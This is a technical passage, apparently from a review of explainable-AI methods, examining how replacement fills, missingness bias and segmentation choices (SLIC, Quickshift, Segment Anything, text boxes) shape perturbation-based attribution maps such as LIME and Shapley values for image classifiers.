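$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x})]\bigr),$$

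twice the difference between the average output when the segment is visible and the average output overall. If the replacement looks like the original, the two averages coincide. They also worked through a detector that fires when every pixel of some shape is brighter than a threshold. Where a segment's mean is itself above the threshold, replacing the segment with that mean leaves the detector on, and the segment gets roughly zero. Black would have switched the detector off. These are results about formulas, and nobody has counted how often real photographs run into them. But a user can check a suspicious zero cheaply, by looking at whether the replacement changed the segment at all.

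### Kinds of replacement

The common replacements differ most in where their content comes from.

| Replacement | What fills the region | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | black, grey or the mean colour of a dataset | fixed in advance |
| Noise | a random value for each pixel | fixed distribution |
| Patch substitution | pixels from another image | other images |
| Sampled colour | one colour drawn from the rest of the image or the area nearby | mainly visible pixels |
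| Inpainting | content that an algorithm or a generative model predicts | visible pixels |
| Blur | a smoothed copy of the region | hidden pixels |
| Segment mean | the region's own average colour | hidden pixels |
| Pixel shuffling | the region's own pixels in random order | hidden pixels |

Blücher and colleagues distinguish two principled ways of filling a region. Let $x_S$ be the visible part of the image and $h$ a filling for the rest, drawn from a distribution $q$. The classifier's output for the visible part alone is then the average

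$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\bigl[f(x_S, h)\bigr].$$

Marginal replacement draws the hidden content $h$ from $p(h)$, the distribution of content that might occur there in any image, regardless of what is still visible. Conditional replacement draws $h$ from $p(h \mid x_S)$, the distribution of content that plausibly fits the visible part $x_S$. Patches from random training images are marginal replacements, and a dataset's mean colour is a simple substitute for them. Inpainting is meant to approximate conditional replacement.

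The choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters whenever parts of an image predict each other. Suppose that a car's two headlights always have the same brightness, 0.5 on average, and that a classifier's output is the brightness of the left one. In one photograph, both headlights have brightness 0.9. With marginal replacement, hiding the left headlight lowers the output by 0.4 on average and hiding the right one does nothing. With conditional replacement, hiding either one alone does nothing, because the hidden headlight is filled in to match the visible one. Kernel SHAP, which also hides both together, assigns the left and right headlights 0.4 and 0 with marginal replacement. With conditional replacement it assigns them 0.2 each, so half of the attribution goes to a headlight that the classifier never uses. Marginal replacement avoids this, but it shows the classifier cars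 with mismatched headlights, which do not exist, and a real network may respond to such images in ways unrelated to headlights. There is reason to prefer marginal replacement for learning what the network computes, and conditional replacement for learning which parts of the image carry the information.

Blur, the segment mean and shuffling all fill a hidden region using its own pixels. Blur removes fine detail, the segment mean removes variation and shuffling removes arrangement, but each keeps the region's other properties. What remains can still be evidence for the correct class, even when the mask covers the whole image. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred the whole of 2,000 photographs using Meaningful Perturbation's default radius, and a ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of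 0.32.

### Five replacements on the same radar images

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, compared replacements on a task where pixel values have a physical meaning. Their network, a standard U-Net, labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. Water looks dark because it returns little of the radar signal. The data were about 450 hand-labelled images, each 512 pixels wide, from eleven floods. To score each patch, they altered it and averaged the drop in the probability of water over all the pixels the network had labelled as water, leaving out the patch itself. A patch of dry land gets a positive score if altering it makes the network less sure of the water elsewhere.

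| Replacement | Typical map |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | positive almost everywhere, higher on land than on water |
| Mean of the background class | varies with the scene, sometimes with reversed signs |
| One value drawn from the surroundings | like the background mean, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | like the background mean, smoother and with more contrast |
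| Shuffled pixels | concentrated along shorelines |

Filling a hidden region of a radar image with the channel minimum makes it look like water, although the minimum may seem neutral, as black does in a photograph. When Schlegel and Hänsch used this fill on dry land, the network responded as if water were there, and its predictions for the real water got worse. They attribute the worse predictions to the contrast between the very dark patch and its surroundings. The resulting attribution maps mark land as the main evidence for water.

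Shuffling the pixels in a patch keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. This has little effect in the middle of a lake or a field. At a shoreline, it mixes water with land, and the predicted probability of water falls. A river narrower than the patch disappears into the mixture. These maps therefore show that the network depends on continuous boundaries, which maps made by replacing patches with constant values do not isolate.

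The three replacements in the middle rows gave similar maps because most of the dataset is land. A random value from the surroundings or a random patch from another image is therefore usually land too, and over repeated draws both approach the background mean.

Some of the maps contradict each other. In images with wide rivers and a lot of water, filling patches with the background mean made water count for the river prediction and land count against it. Shuffling reversed both effects, and filling with the channel minimum made both water and land count for the prediction.

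To test which maps were more faithful, Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions in order of their scores and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and real water and is 1 for a perfect match. With the maps from the channel minimum, the Dice score stayed near 0.8 for a long time, so the prediction did not depend on the regions those maps ranked highest. In images with little water, the score fell only after 85 to 95 per cent of the ranked regions had been removed, when the removal reached the water. The background mean did well in some groups of images and badly in others, depending on whether its maps ranked water first. Shuffling did well on images with small, scattered areas of water, but Schlegel and Hänsch suspect this is a coincidence, because patches in those images contain a lot of shoreline and a map of boundaries therefore ranks water highly too. They found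 no replacement that was generally more faithful.

They also varied the size and shape of the patches, filling each one with the background mean. Squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide cover 1/4096, 1/256 and 1/16 of the image. Smaller patches gave smaller scores because a smaller change to the input changes the output less, so scores from different patch sizes are not directly comparable. A large square over a narrow river also covers both banks, so its score mixes the contributions of the river and the banks. Small squares and superpixels that followed the river avoided most of this mixing, but the small squares needed more computation.

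The study covers one network and the 44 test images left after cloudy scenes were excluded. Schlegel and Hänsch divided the images into five groups by eye, from a plot of seven properties, four of which came from the maps they had made with the background mean. The differences in sign between groups under this replacement are therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen, but the disagreement between replacements on the same images does not depend on the grouping.

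### Images unlike anything in the training data

The classifier in the linear example handled every replacement correctly. A trained network may not, because a photograph with grey or black holes is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network learned from. The probability may then fall because the image is strange, not because the content is hidden. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391, while greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, even though the car was still in view.

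Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With only a quarter of an image hidden, the predictions were already largely unrelated to the original one. With half hidden, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, that resemble an image full of black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when the first patches removed were those least likely to matter. Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour or random pixels had much the same effect as black. Blur had a weaker effect, but it also leaves the object partly visible.

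A common measure of the bias compares how often the network gives each answer with and without masking:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}\bigr) = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

If a network classifies half of clean scans as healthy and half as tumours, but classifies 90 per cent of masked scans as healthy, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The measure compares only the total share of each class, so a network that swapped every answer under masking would score a perfect 0, because its shares would still be half and half.

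The bias affects maps directly. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the patches overlapped hardly more than those from random maps. The colours were black, white and six fully saturated ones such as pure red. This is a wider range than most people would consider, so maps made with two shades of grey would presumably agree better. Jain and colleagues also tested the maps by removing the top-ranked patches, and the network's answers changed about as fast for a random map as for its own LIME map. Masks learned by the method of Meaningful Perturbation, with black as the replacement, did no better.

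Agarwal and Nguyen's results suggest why such maps are unstable. LIME generated 100,000 greyed-out images from 200 photographs, and the network assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the network gives the right class a probability close to zero for nearly every altered image, whichever segments are hidden, the regression has almost nothing to fit except noise.

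### What R-OMS measures

Blücher and colleagues compare replacements with a score that doesn't require any attribution maps, called R-OMS (for "reference out-of-model-scope"). To compute it, they hide segments in random order and average the probability of the original class over all stages, from the untouched image to the fully hidden one. A high score means that the network still recognises the image after much of it has been hidden. R-OMS is the measure of retained confidence mentioned earlier, which the replacement affected about two and a half times as much as the number of segments did and five times as much as their shape did.

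Patches from training images did badly even though their content is natural, apparently because they contradict the rest of the picture. Mean-colour patches, which look artificial to people, disrupted the standard ResNet-50 but had little effect on a ResNet-50 of identical design whose more modern training procedure had included heavily altered images. Whether an image is out of distribution therefore depends on the network, and people cannot judge it by eye. Simple fillings did better with a few large segments, while inpainting did better with many small ones, which are easier to fill in convincingly.

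R-OMS is a limited measure of how good a replacement is because it hides segments at random, whether or not they matter to the prediction. With a useful replacement, the network should stay confident when something irrelevant is hidden and lose confidence when the object is hidden. R-OMS mixes these two cases, so a high score can mean that the replacement removed little. Leaving the image unchanged would get the best score, and LIME's segment mean comes close to doing that on a plain segment. A generative model given half of a dog may paint the other half back in, which raises the score by restoring the evidence. A low score is not always a fault either, since hiding half of an image should reduce the network's confidence to some extent.

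Agarwal and Nguyen ran a version of the second test. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and counted how often Inception-v3, a network from 2015, still classified the species correctly.

| Bird region | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

They describe birds behind blur or grey as three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. That is right for blur, but the factor for grey is only 1.5. The network gave even fewer correct answers with noise than with inpainting. Noise may have removed the bird more thoroughly or merely confused the network more, and we can't determine which from accuracy alone.

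Blücher and colleagues compared the maps produced with two perturbation types, using a ResNet-50 and images with 25 segments. Shapley values computed with a simple inpainting algorithm reached an SRG of 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour reached 0.40. The test also used the inpainting algorithm to remove segments, which favoured the first set of maps. When the test used the mean colour instead, the second set scored higher.

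### Inpainting and its price

If strange images are the problem, one remedy is to fill hidden regions more realistically. Agarwal and Nguyen did this in three attribution methods with DeepFill-v1, a generative inpainting model, and changed nothing else. The third method, MP2, is their simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation, without penalties. The table gives their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50; lower is better for both scores.

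| Method | Localisation error, usual filling | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion, usual filling | Deletion, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

All six comparisons favour inpainting, though the gains in localisation are small. Drawing a box around the entire image gives an error of 39.7 per cent, and inpainting moved the sliding patch's error from slightly above that figure to slightly below it. In most of Agarwal and Nguyen's comparisons, inpainting also made the maps less sensitive to changes in the patch size, LIME's random masks or the size of MP2's mask. For LIME, this advantage over grey was about three times as large with 150 superpixels as with 50, but on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects LIME was often more stable with grey.

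When a sliding patch 53 pixels wide lay entirely outside the object, filling it with grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while inpainting it changed the probability by 0.04. Grey patches therefore give false importance to the area around the object, and inpainting improves the map by roughly halving this effect.

Inpainting works only if the model can fill the hidden region plausibly from what is still visible. DeepFill-v1 can replace a bird with plausible branches and sky, but when only the bird was visible, it put feathers and beaks in the background. FIDO-CA, an earlier method that uses the same inpainting model, depends on generating backgrounds in this way, and Agarwal and Nguyen attribute FIDO-CA's weaker results to this failure. LIME and RISE hide about half of the image at a time, so they can also leave an inpainting model with little context.

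Inpainting with generative models takes a lot of computation. DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor in 2019. At that rate, inpainting alone takes more than three minutes for a LIME map from 1,000 masks and almost 15 minutes for a sliding-patch map with 4,356 positions. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps, produce better fillings, and in 2024 they had the highest R-OMS scores that Blücher and colleagues measured. However, they were too slow to include in the comparison of Shapley values above.

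*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection: a generated image may look plausible and still be out of distribution, and the map now reflects the generator's guesses as well as the classifier. The headlight example supports the second point, because even with a perfect inpainting model, the map would credit the headlight, which the classifier ignores. Qiu and colleagues prefer to keep the crude fillings and correct for them. They train an additional module that rates each altered image from 0 (no more natural than a fully grey image) to 1 (as natural as the original), and multiply the classifier's probability by this rating. This reduces the influence of odd images that get a high probability by accident. It cannot repair the failure that Jain and colleagues found, where the probability of the right class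 collapses, because multiplying by a number no greater than 1 cannot raise that probability.

### Changing the network instead

Another remedy is to train the network to handle masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. Its predictions then held up much better under masking, and its LIME map beat a random map in the removal test, as it should. Retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The bigger drawback is that it produces a different network, so a map of what the retrained network relies on may not hold for the one already in use. This problem doesn't arise if developers include masking in the original training, and the modern ResNet-50 in Blücher and colleagues' comparison suggests that they may already do so in effect.

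Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes much less computation than retraining. They leave the network unchanged and apply a linear formula, $R(z) = Wz + b$, to its logits $z$, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the original output for the full image. On three sets of medical images this reduced missingness bias, often by more than retraining did. On brain scans it also improved the maps from LIME and SHAP, as measured by whether the top-ranked patches are enough to preserve the prediction. The number of parameters to fit grows from 6 with two classes to 1,001,000 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where overfitting becomes a risk.

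The correction's effect on a map warrants caution for two reasons. First, its training target for a scan with a tumour is "tumour" even when the mask hides the whole tumour, so training rewards answers that do not depend on the evidence. The test of sufficiency rewards the same thing. Second, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's scores are linear in the model. If LIME explains the logits, the corrected map for a class is therefore a weighted sum of the uncorrected maps for all the classes, and $b$ has no effect on it. A single correction of this kind can mix the existing maps better, but it cannot recover information that none of them contained.

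### Leaving the region out

With a vision transformer, a user can remove the hidden region instead of replacing it. The network cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can drop the hidden region's tokens. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a complete grid of pixels, so the hidden pixels still need replacement values.

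In 2022, Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer with dropped tokens kept its original prediction or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. Retraining it on incomplete images made little difference. The transformer's LIME maps passed the removal test that the ResNet-50's had failed. Part of the advantage came from the architecture, since the transformer also handled black patches far better than the ResNet-50 did, though not as well as dropped tokens. Blücher and colleagues later found that diffusion inpainting and dropping tokens had similar effects on a transformer's confidence and internal activations, which is some evidence that both come close to removing a region neutrally.

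Jain and colleagues also report that these LIME maps agree perfectly across replacement colours. They have to agree, because dropping tokens uses no replacement colour, but a new set of random masks would still change the map. Dropping also works only on whole tokens, so hiding a superpixel removes parts of its neighbours too, and it cannot use the continuous masks of Meaningful Perturbation.

Newer tests on transformers are less reassuring. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a larger transformer, ViT-B16, on medical images. When they blacked out patches of brain scans, its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even where the tumour was still visible. Hiding the patches from the network's attention, as Jain and colleagues did, often left more bias than Sridhar and colleagues' linear correction. They also tested a different kind of model, XGBoost, on three tables of medical data. Its built-in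 support for missing values made the bias worse on two of them, so a built-in way to omit an input is not necessarily neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the deletion score depended on the choice of colour as much for a vision transformer as for a ResNet-50.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, dropped one token at a time to find out whether transformers rely on the object or on something else in the picture, such as a watermark. They compared the results with those of a test that adds noise to the object or to its surroundings. On 4,375 ImageNet photographs, the two tests agreed in 59.5 to 79.5 per cent of cases, depending on how the network was trained and how the scores were summarised, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. For a transformer with ordinary supervised training,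 they gave opposite results on more than a third of the photographs. The replacement may not explain all of this disagreement, because one test removes single patches and the other disturbs entire regions, with outlines from a different source.

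## Segmentation: what counts as one feature

Dropping tokens from a vision transformer fixes the segments as squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Other perturbation methods let the user choose the segments. If an image has $d$ segments (the $S$ of the pipeline formulas) and the method scores whole segments, the map contains at most $d$ different values. A map of 16 large squares cannot show that a network relies on a dog's eye, however many masks the user samples.

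The segments also determine how many weights a surrogate model has to estimate. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* points out that they determine how plausible the altered images are, too. A scanned letter still looks like a letter when a whole line of text is hidden, but it may not when the hidden segment is a jagged patch of text and margin.

### How the algorithms cut an image

A grid ignores the content of the image, and the user sets the number of rows and columns. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of that space, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a segment. The user sets the size of the kernel that measures density and the maximum length of a link, but cannot directly set the number of segments. Garreau and Mardaoui got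 an average of about 60 per image. *Inpainting Insights* (July 2026) still described Quickshift as LIME's default.

SLIC works in the same five dimensions. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as a version of k-means clustering. It places $k$ centres on a regular grid, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. "Nearest" combines the colour difference $c$ and the distance in pixels $\ell$:

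$$D = \sqrt{c^2 + \left(\kappa\,\frac{\ell}{s}\right)^2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{N/k},$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $s$ the initial spacing of the centres and $\kappa$ a setting called compactness. On an image 224 pixels wide, $k = 49$ gives a spacing of 32 pixels. Suppose that a pixel lies 8 pixels from one centre and 24 from another, matches the second centre's colour exactly and differs from the first by 12 units. With $\kappa = 10$, its distances are 12.3 and 7.5, so it joins the second segment. With $\kappa = 20$, they are 13 and 15, and it joins the first. A low compactness therefore gives ragged segments that follow colour, and a high one gives segments close to squares.

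SLIC may not produce exactly $k$ segments. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) used LIME with an upper limit of 150 segments, and SLIC determined the actual number for each image. Two maps made with "150 superpixels" may therefore differ in $d$.

Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, is a neural network trained to outline whatever lies at a given point. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used it to supply LIME's segments. They queried it at a grid of 32 × 32 points, which produces outlines that overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. LIME needs each pixel to belong to exactly one segment, so they added three rules, each of which is another hyperparameter. They discarded any outline smaller than 500 pixels, kept the larger of two nested outlines (the person, not the person's clothing) and assigned leftover pixels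 to the nearest segment.

The table adds two older algorithms that appear in the experiments below.

| Segmentation | What forms a segment | Main settings | Number of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | a rectangle | rows and columns | exact |
| Quickshift | pixels that lead to the same density peak | kernel size, maximum distance | depends on the image |
| SLIC | a cluster in colour and position | $k$, compactness | roughly $k$ or fewer |
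| Felzenszwalb | neighbouring pixels with small differences | scale, minimum size | depends on the image |
| Compact Watershed | an area flooded outwards from a marker until it meets another | number of markers, compactness | close to the number of markers |
| Segment Anything | an outline that a trained network predicts | points per side | depends on the image |

### When a shape spans several segments

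In 2021, Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME does when a segment boundary runs through the object a model detects. Their model outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the image contains the shape, the shape spans $p$ segments, and hidden segments are replaced with black, then hiding any one of those $p$ segments changes the output to 0.

LIME keeps each segment with probability 1/2, so all $p$ are visible in $1/2^p$ of the masks. Among the masks that keep one particular segment of the shape, the other $p-1$ are visible in $1/2^{p-1}$. With a wide kernel, LIME's score is twice the difference between these two averages:

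$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

For a segment outside the shape, both averages are $1/2^p$ and the score is 0. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the result on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks and five runs, and the scores were close to the prediction.

| Segments in the shape, $p$ | LIME, each | LIME, total | Hiding one at a time, each | Shapley value, each |
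|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.125 |

Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the segments, which is accurate for two segments. With more than two, the total also shrinks. With eight segments, LIME's scores for the whole shape add up to 0.06, although the detector depends on nothing else. Shapley values always add up to 1 here. Hiding one segment at a time gives every segment the full score, because hiding any of them stops the detection.

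Even a one-pixel overlap triggers the effect. If 99 of a shape's 100 pixels lie in one segment and the last lies in a neighbour, both segments get 0.5. Moving the boundary one pixel, so that the first segment contains the whole shape, would give the first segment 1 and the second 0. A real network usually responds more gradually than this detector, so one pixel should matter less.

Cutting one part of a shape more finely than another also distorts the comparison between them. Suppose the left half of the shape is one segment and the right half another, each scoring 0.5. If the algorithm cuts the left half into three, perhaps because its colours vary more, then $p = 4$ and every piece gets 0.125, so the left half totals 0.375 and the right half 0.125. With Shapley values, the totals are 0.75 and 0.25. Either way, the left half looks three times as important as the right, even though the model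 has not changed.

The formula gives the same scores for a model that outputs 1 if *any* of the $p$ segments is visible, like the classifier that needs only one of a dog's ears. The output averages 1 when a given segment is visible and $1 - 1/2^p$ overall, so LIME's score is again $1/2^{p-1}$. The Shapley value is again $1/p$. Hiding one segment at a time gives every segment a score of 0 when $p$ is at least 2, so it is the only one of the three methods that distinguishes a model that needs every part from a model that needs any part. Finer segments therefore weaken LIME's scores for both kinds of model.

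Linear classifiers don't have this problem because their LIME score for a segment is a sum over its pixels, so cutting a segment in two splits the score but preserves the total. The problem arises when pixels matter only in combination, as one would expect when a network recognises an object.

Another option is to score single pixels first and then add up the scores in each segment. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that for smooth models, LIME's scores resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each segment, with LIME's replacement image as the baseline. They compared the top five segments from each method using the Jaccard index, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. The index was 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer. For Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.35, against about 0.05 for a random choice. On a large network, the order of segmenting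 and scoring therefore makes a considerable difference.

### Patches smaller and larger than the object

In sliding-patch occlusion, each patch counts as one feature, and its width has much the same effect as the size of a segment. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2020 on two artificial images, each showing a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide. One ball was 19 pixels across and the other 84. They computed attribution maps for both images with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

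For the large ball, the three smallest patches gave blank maps. A 29-pixel patch covers only about 15 per cent of that ball, and the network evidently recognised the ball from the part left uncovered. The image contained almost nothing else to recognise, but someone who saw only the blank map might conclude that the network did not use the ball.

For the small ball, the marked area grew with the patch and ended up much larger than the ball, because a larger patch overlaps the ball from more positions. A patch 53 pixels wide overlaps a ball 19 pixels wide from 71 horizontal positions, and likewise vertically. If any overlap lowers the probability, the map marks a square 71 pixels wide, with almost 14 times the area of the square that encloses the ball.

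The right patch size therefore depends on the size of the object. The user of an attribution map may not know that size, and it may vary among the things the network relies on. For example, no single patch size is right for a photograph with one ball in the foreground and another in the distance. The 2026 flood study found a related effect on radar images, where smaller patches gave smaller scores.

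### Text boxes, grids and superpixels on documents

Superpixel algorithms were developed for natural photographs, where a change of colour often marks the edge of an object. On a scanned page, the main changes of colour are between ink and paper. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tested whether LIME works better with segments suited to documents. The researchers used scans from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale pages in 16 classes. They explained predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. They hid segments by turning them black.

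Besides Quickshift, SLIC and a 4 × 4 grid, they used text boxes, the rectangles that a text-recognition program draws around text. They also combined the boxes with increasingly fine grids that divide the rest of the page. In the table, consistency is again the correlation between repeated runs. The last column equals SRG if insertion and deletion use the same replacement.

| Segments | Consistency | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion |
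|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
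| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Quickshift's deletion score is 0.073, where lower is better, and its insertion score is almost the same. The network's confidence was therefore low throughout both curves, whichever segments came first. A random ranking would score about as well, so the low deletion score alone doesn't show that the segments were ranked well.

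The last five rows keep the text boxes and change only how the rest of the page is cut. Consistency falls steadily from 0.875 to 0.615 as the number of segments grows. Having fewer segments is enough to raise consistency, because LIME has fewer weights to estimate from the same masks. If every page were cut into a top half and a bottom half, almost any two runs would agree, but the user would learn almost nothing from them. The ranking of Quickshift, SLIC and the 4 × 4 grid therefore reflects the number of segments as well as their shape, and the table cannot show how much each contributes.

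Highly consistent maps can also be unfaithful. Using text boxes as segments, with the rest of the page as one segment, gave more consistent maps than SLIC, but their SRG was negative, meaning that LIME reliably produced rankings worse than random. The paper reports that LIME's surrogate model fitted the network's outputs best with these segments, but it does not explain their poor insertion and deletion scores. The most likely cause is the huge background segment, because hiding it turns everything except the text black.

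The same point casts some doubt on the best row, which uses text boxes only. The blank paper there apparently belongs to no segment, so it stays white throughout. Insertion then starts from a page with its margins and layout intact, which is probably easier than starting from a black page. Text boxes may well deserve first place, but better maps don't account for all of their 0.27 lead over the grid.

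A more practical test used the class-specific identification codes printed on many RVL-CDIP scans, which earlier studies had found that networks use as a shortcut. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of the 60 documents examined. With SLIC segments, the code was in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so an analyst who looked only at the top few segments would have missed the shortcut.

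The comparison includes only the 15 documents where text boxes had already succeeded, so we don't know how often SLIC would find a code that text boxes miss. Still, independent evidence shows that the shortcut is real, and a segmentation that drops it to rank 39 is a poor tool for finding it.

The paper attributes the code's diluted score to SLIC merging the code with the background. The shape detector suggests that merging can't fully explain it. With that detector, a segment that contains the entire shape scores 1 however much else it contains, and the score drops only when a boundary cuts the shape. In one of the paper's examples, SLIC split the code across several segments. Splitting is at least as likely a cause as merging, and it calls for larger segments, whereas merging calls for smaller ones. Text boxes avoid both problems because they fit the code.

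### A network with known weights

None of these experiments can compare a map with the truth, since nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained network uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of several predetermined colours and picks the most frequent one. Each image has four patches (triangles, squares or circles) in different colours on a nearly black background. Each pixel in a patch has an equal chance of being the patch's colour or the background colour. Only the coloured pixels matter, and they all matter equally.

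With $a_j$ for the map's value at pixel $j$ and $g_j$ for the true value, they calculated

$$P = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the map's total that falls on relevant pixels, and recall $R$ is how much of the relevant area the map covers. LIME's $F_1$ was below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb segments, between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift, and above 0.6 with Segment Anything. The network, the images and the formula for the scores stayed the same, so the differences come from the segments.

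No segmentation into whole patches could do much better than these thresholds, even though they look low. If a segment matches a patch perfectly, every pixel in it gets the same score, including the half that are background. Precision is then 0.5 and recall at most 1, so $F_1$ is at most about 0.67. LIME with Segment Anything therefore came close to the best result that patch-sized segments allow.

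This network also suits Segment Anything unusually well. The network counts pixels and does not represent objects, but the pixels it counts happen to lie in compact shapes that are easy to outline. Zhang and colleagues stress that passing such a test does not show that a method is faithful in general. The failure of LIME with Felzenszwalb segments is more informative, because it shows that the method can misplace the evidence even for a model that only counts pixels.

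### Adapting the segments to the task

LIME's default segments are a poor choice for some images. In 2019, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* reported a test on microscope images of blood cells, using a ResNet-50 trained to detect malaria. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, the researchers compared LIME's top segment with the area a person had marked as the parasite. The Jaccard index was 0.52 for Quickshift with LIME's default settings, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact Watershed.

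The researchers had tuned the other three algorithms to maximise this index. When they tuned Quickshift too, its index rose to 0.89, so most of the gap between Quickshift and the best algorithm came from settings. The index also measures agreement with a person, so the figures do little to show whether the network used the parasite. Small, even superpixels also suit a small, round target, and the researchers expected Compact Watershed to do worse on large, uneven features.

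Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) found that automatic superpixels fail on noisy images, on partly covered objects and on patterns such as a zebra's stripes, where the strongest edges are not the edges of the object. Their tool, *LIMEcraft*, therefore lets the user draw an outline or load one from a file, then uses k-means clustering to divide the inside and the outside separately. A radiologist, for instance, can outline a lesion and check whether the network responds to it.

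The user also chooses how many segments go inside the outline and how many outside. The tool's suggested numbers keep the inside and outside segments equal in size. Hryniewska and colleagues recommend using more segments inside when the object has fine detail, but the shape detector shows that cutting an object into more pieces can lower the score of each piece. A lesion might then look less important because the user split it into more segments to see it in more detail.

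Segment Anything automates the outlining. Knab and colleagues compared it with four conventional algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the 2019 network EfficientNetB4. They adjusted the conventional algorithms to give similar numbers of segments, about 21 per image, which removes the main weakness of the document study. Each explanation consisted of at most the top three segments. The deletion check counts the photographs whose prediction changes when the explanation is hidden, and the preservation check counts those whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation is visible. The compactness score is lower for smaller explanations. The last column comes from a survey in which 87 people rated explanations from 1 to 5.

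| Segments | Deletion check | Preservation check | Compactness | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Compact Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

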